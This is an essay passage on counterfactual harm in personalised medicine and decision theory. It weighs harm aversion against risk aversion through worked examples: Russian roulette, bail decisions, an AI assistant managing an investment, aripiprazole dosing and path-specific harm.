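In their *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), Sarvet and Stensrud show that a trial and records together prove that a treatment harms some individuals if and only if they also prove that it lowers the average outcome of either those who would choose it or those who would decline it. They conclude that counterfactual reasoning is unnecessary for detecting harm.

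Their result concerns whether the data prove that there is *any* harm, not how much. It also leaves out knowledge from other sources. A trial of treatment 2 would not prove that it harms anyone, since the lower bound on harm is zero, but a pharmacologist who understands the allergy could still be confident that the treatment kills some patients who would have lived without it.

Dawid and Senn give another example that supports their opponents more than they suggest. The trial results are the same, but the records are different and imply only that the harm is between 0% and 12%. They warn that balancing benefit against harm could again lead to the wrong decision. But the benefit is always 28 percentage points more than the harm, so if the harm is 12%, the benefit is 40%. Even if each harm counts three times as much as each benefit, the weighted harm is only 36%, and the patient gets the drug.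 With the trial alone, the harm could have been as high as 21%, and the same rule would not have settled whether to give the drug.

### Russian roulette and outcomes that depend on chance

In 2025 Gelman and Mikhaeil added an objection based on Russian roulette. A player must choose between a gun that kills with probability 1/6 and one that kills with probability 1/7. Suppose saving his life by choosing the safer gun counts half as much as saving it by choosing the more dangerous one. If the two guns' outcomes are independent, choosing the safer gun saves him with probability 1/6 × 6/7 = 1/7, which counts as 1/14. Choosing the more dangerous gun saves him with probability 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42, which counts in full and is more than 1/14. Under this weighting he should choose the more dangerous gun, which is absurd.

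Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that the same preferences can be reasonable elsewhere. In their example, a judge decides whether to release defendants before trial or require cash bail. Bail would prevent the rearrest of 14% of defendants and cause the rearrest of another 12%. A judge who worries more about the rearrests bail would cause may prefer release, even though bail slightly lowers the overall rearrest rate. The example is not decisive, because bail is itself a burden. A judge could prefer release for that reason alone, without considering what would have happened to each defendant under the other decision.

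Koch and colleagues' main result is that giving harm extra weight can satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, which critics had argued it violates. Their proof takes a person's preferences to be about what happens together with what would have happened under another option. The result doesn't make the weight easier to apply. They report that average utility under such preferences can be calculated from trial results only when the utility is a sum of terms that each depend on the outcome of a single option. A utility that gives harm extra weight doesn't have this form, because harm depends on two outcomes at once.

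The roulette example seems absurd largely because nothing about the player determines which gun would kill him. Medicine may sometimes be like this. In *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Watson and Beckers (2026) study models in which the outcome is partly random even when we know all its causes. In such a model, once we fix those causes, the outcome with a treatment is independent of what the outcome would have been without it.

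Suppose a pill raises every patient's chance of survival from 50% to 51%, and survival is otherwise pure chance. By this account, the pill harms 0.50 × 0.49 = 24.5% of patients and benefits 25.5%. Anyone with a harm aversion above about 0.04 would have to refuse it, although no patient has a reason to avoid it. Giving harm extra weight is much easier to defend when a drug kills people in identifiable groups, such as those with an allergy.

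Watson and Beckers prove that allowing for chance does not by itself change the bounds. However, it permits assumptions that narrow them. If no patient's chance of survival is ever below 5% or above 95%, with or without treatment, the range of 0% to 20% in the first table shrinks to about 3% to 17%. Whether this assumption is reasonable depends on the disease. It would not hold for treatment 1, for example, because robust patients who receive it are certain to survive.

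### Choosing an investment and a dose

Harm aversion is easy to confuse with risk aversion. Richens and colleagues distinguish them with an example in which an AI assistant manages an investment for Alice. She has invested $80 and expects to get back $100 on average, with a standard deviation of $100. The assistant can multiply her investment by anything up to 20, make a trade that is certain to add $10 to her return, or cancel the investment and return her $80. The default action is to leave the investment alone.

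An assistant that maximises Alice's average return multiplies her investment by 20, so if she would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000. An assistant that subtracts a penalty for variance never makes the clever trade, because that trade leaves all of Alice's original risk in place. Instead, it changes the size of the investment if the penalty is small and cancels it if the penalty is large. An assistant that subtracts a penalty for harm ignores the risk Alice had already taken. It multiplies the investment by 20 if its harm aversion is below about 12, and otherwise makes the clever trade.

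Richens and colleagues also apply their rule to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They use a published model, based on a meta-analysis of randomised trials, that predicts how much a daily dose reduces symptoms. Each extra milligram has less effect as the dose rises, and the strength of the response varies randomly. Harm is measured against a default dose of zero, so it is the average amount by which the drug makes symptoms worse.

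The dose with the greatest average effect is 19.3 mg a day. With a harm aversion of 100, the best dose falls to 17.3 mg. Near the top of the range, a small increase in effect brings a large increase in harm. A lower dose can halve the harm while losing 0.2% of the effect, or cut the harm by 90% while losing 2%.

These percentages look large partly because the harm is so small. The model's parameters imply that at 19.3 mg the drug improves symptoms by about 10.4 points on average and makes about 4 patients in 1,000 worse than they would have been without it, for an expected harm of about 0.005 points. At 17.3 mg the average improvement is 10.3 points, and about 1 patient in 1,000 is worse off. With so little harm to avoid, only a harm aversion as high as 100 moves the dose by 2 mg. Someone with the same aversion would clearly refuse treatment 2.

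The figures also depend on treating the random variation in the model as variation between patients. In a meta-analysis, random effects ordinarily describe differences between trials. If they do so here, the model provides little information about how many patients the drug makes worse, and the trials' average results could not supply what is missing.

### How the choice of paths changes a decision

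All these decisions used total harm. The theorem that connects harm and benefit to expected utility fails for path-specific harm, because benefit minus harm then equals the difference in utility between what happened and a mixed world that the default action would not produce.

The petty theft in the market and the mercy shot are both examples of this. Bob's utility is 1 if Alice acts, 0 if she refrains, and 2 in the mixed world where she refrains and Eve still does nothing. Suppose Alice scores each action by Bob's utility minus λ times the harm she does him. The default is to refrain, so refraining does no harm and scores 0.

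| Harm in the penalty | Benefit − harm | Score if Alice acts | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 | Acts, whatever λ is |
| Direct | 0 − 1 = −1 | 1 − λ | Refrains if λ is above 1 |

Using total harm, benefit minus harm is 1, which equals what Bob gains from Alice acting. Using direct harm, it is −1, even though Bob still gains 1. So if Alice gives direct harm enough weight, she will let Eve do something worse to Bob rather than harm him herself.

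The result is stranger with the more realistic utilities used earlier (100 for life, 10 for a painless death, 0 for death by torture). Shooting Bob then scores 10 − 90λ, so Alice refrains once λ is above about 0.11. If she can take $1 of his $100 to stop Eve from taking all of it, the theft scores 99 − λ, so she refrains only if λ is above 99. With λ = 1, she steals the dollar but doesn't shoot Bob, leaving him to be tortured to death, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the usual verdicts on the two acts.

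A penalty for total harm already makes Alice more careful when she is unsure what Eve will do, so someone who distrusts her predictions may not need a penalty for direct harm. Suppose Eve may let Bob go unharmed. With the same utilities and λ = 0, Alice shoots Bob if she is more than 90% sure that Eve will torture him to death. With λ = 1 she has to be about 95% sure, because killing a man who would have gone free now counts against her twice. A penalty for direct harm with λ = 1 stops her from shooting even if she is certain that Eve will torture him to death.

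Sometimes the purpose is to stop an agent from using a path. In 2022 Farquhar, Carey and Everitt proposed path-specific objectives, which train an AI system to pursue only the effects of its actions that bypass parts of the world it should not manipulate. A news recommender trained this way would gain nothing by changing its readers' political views to get more clicks. But if Alice's goal excluded every effect that passes through Eve, she would have no reason to rescue Bob.
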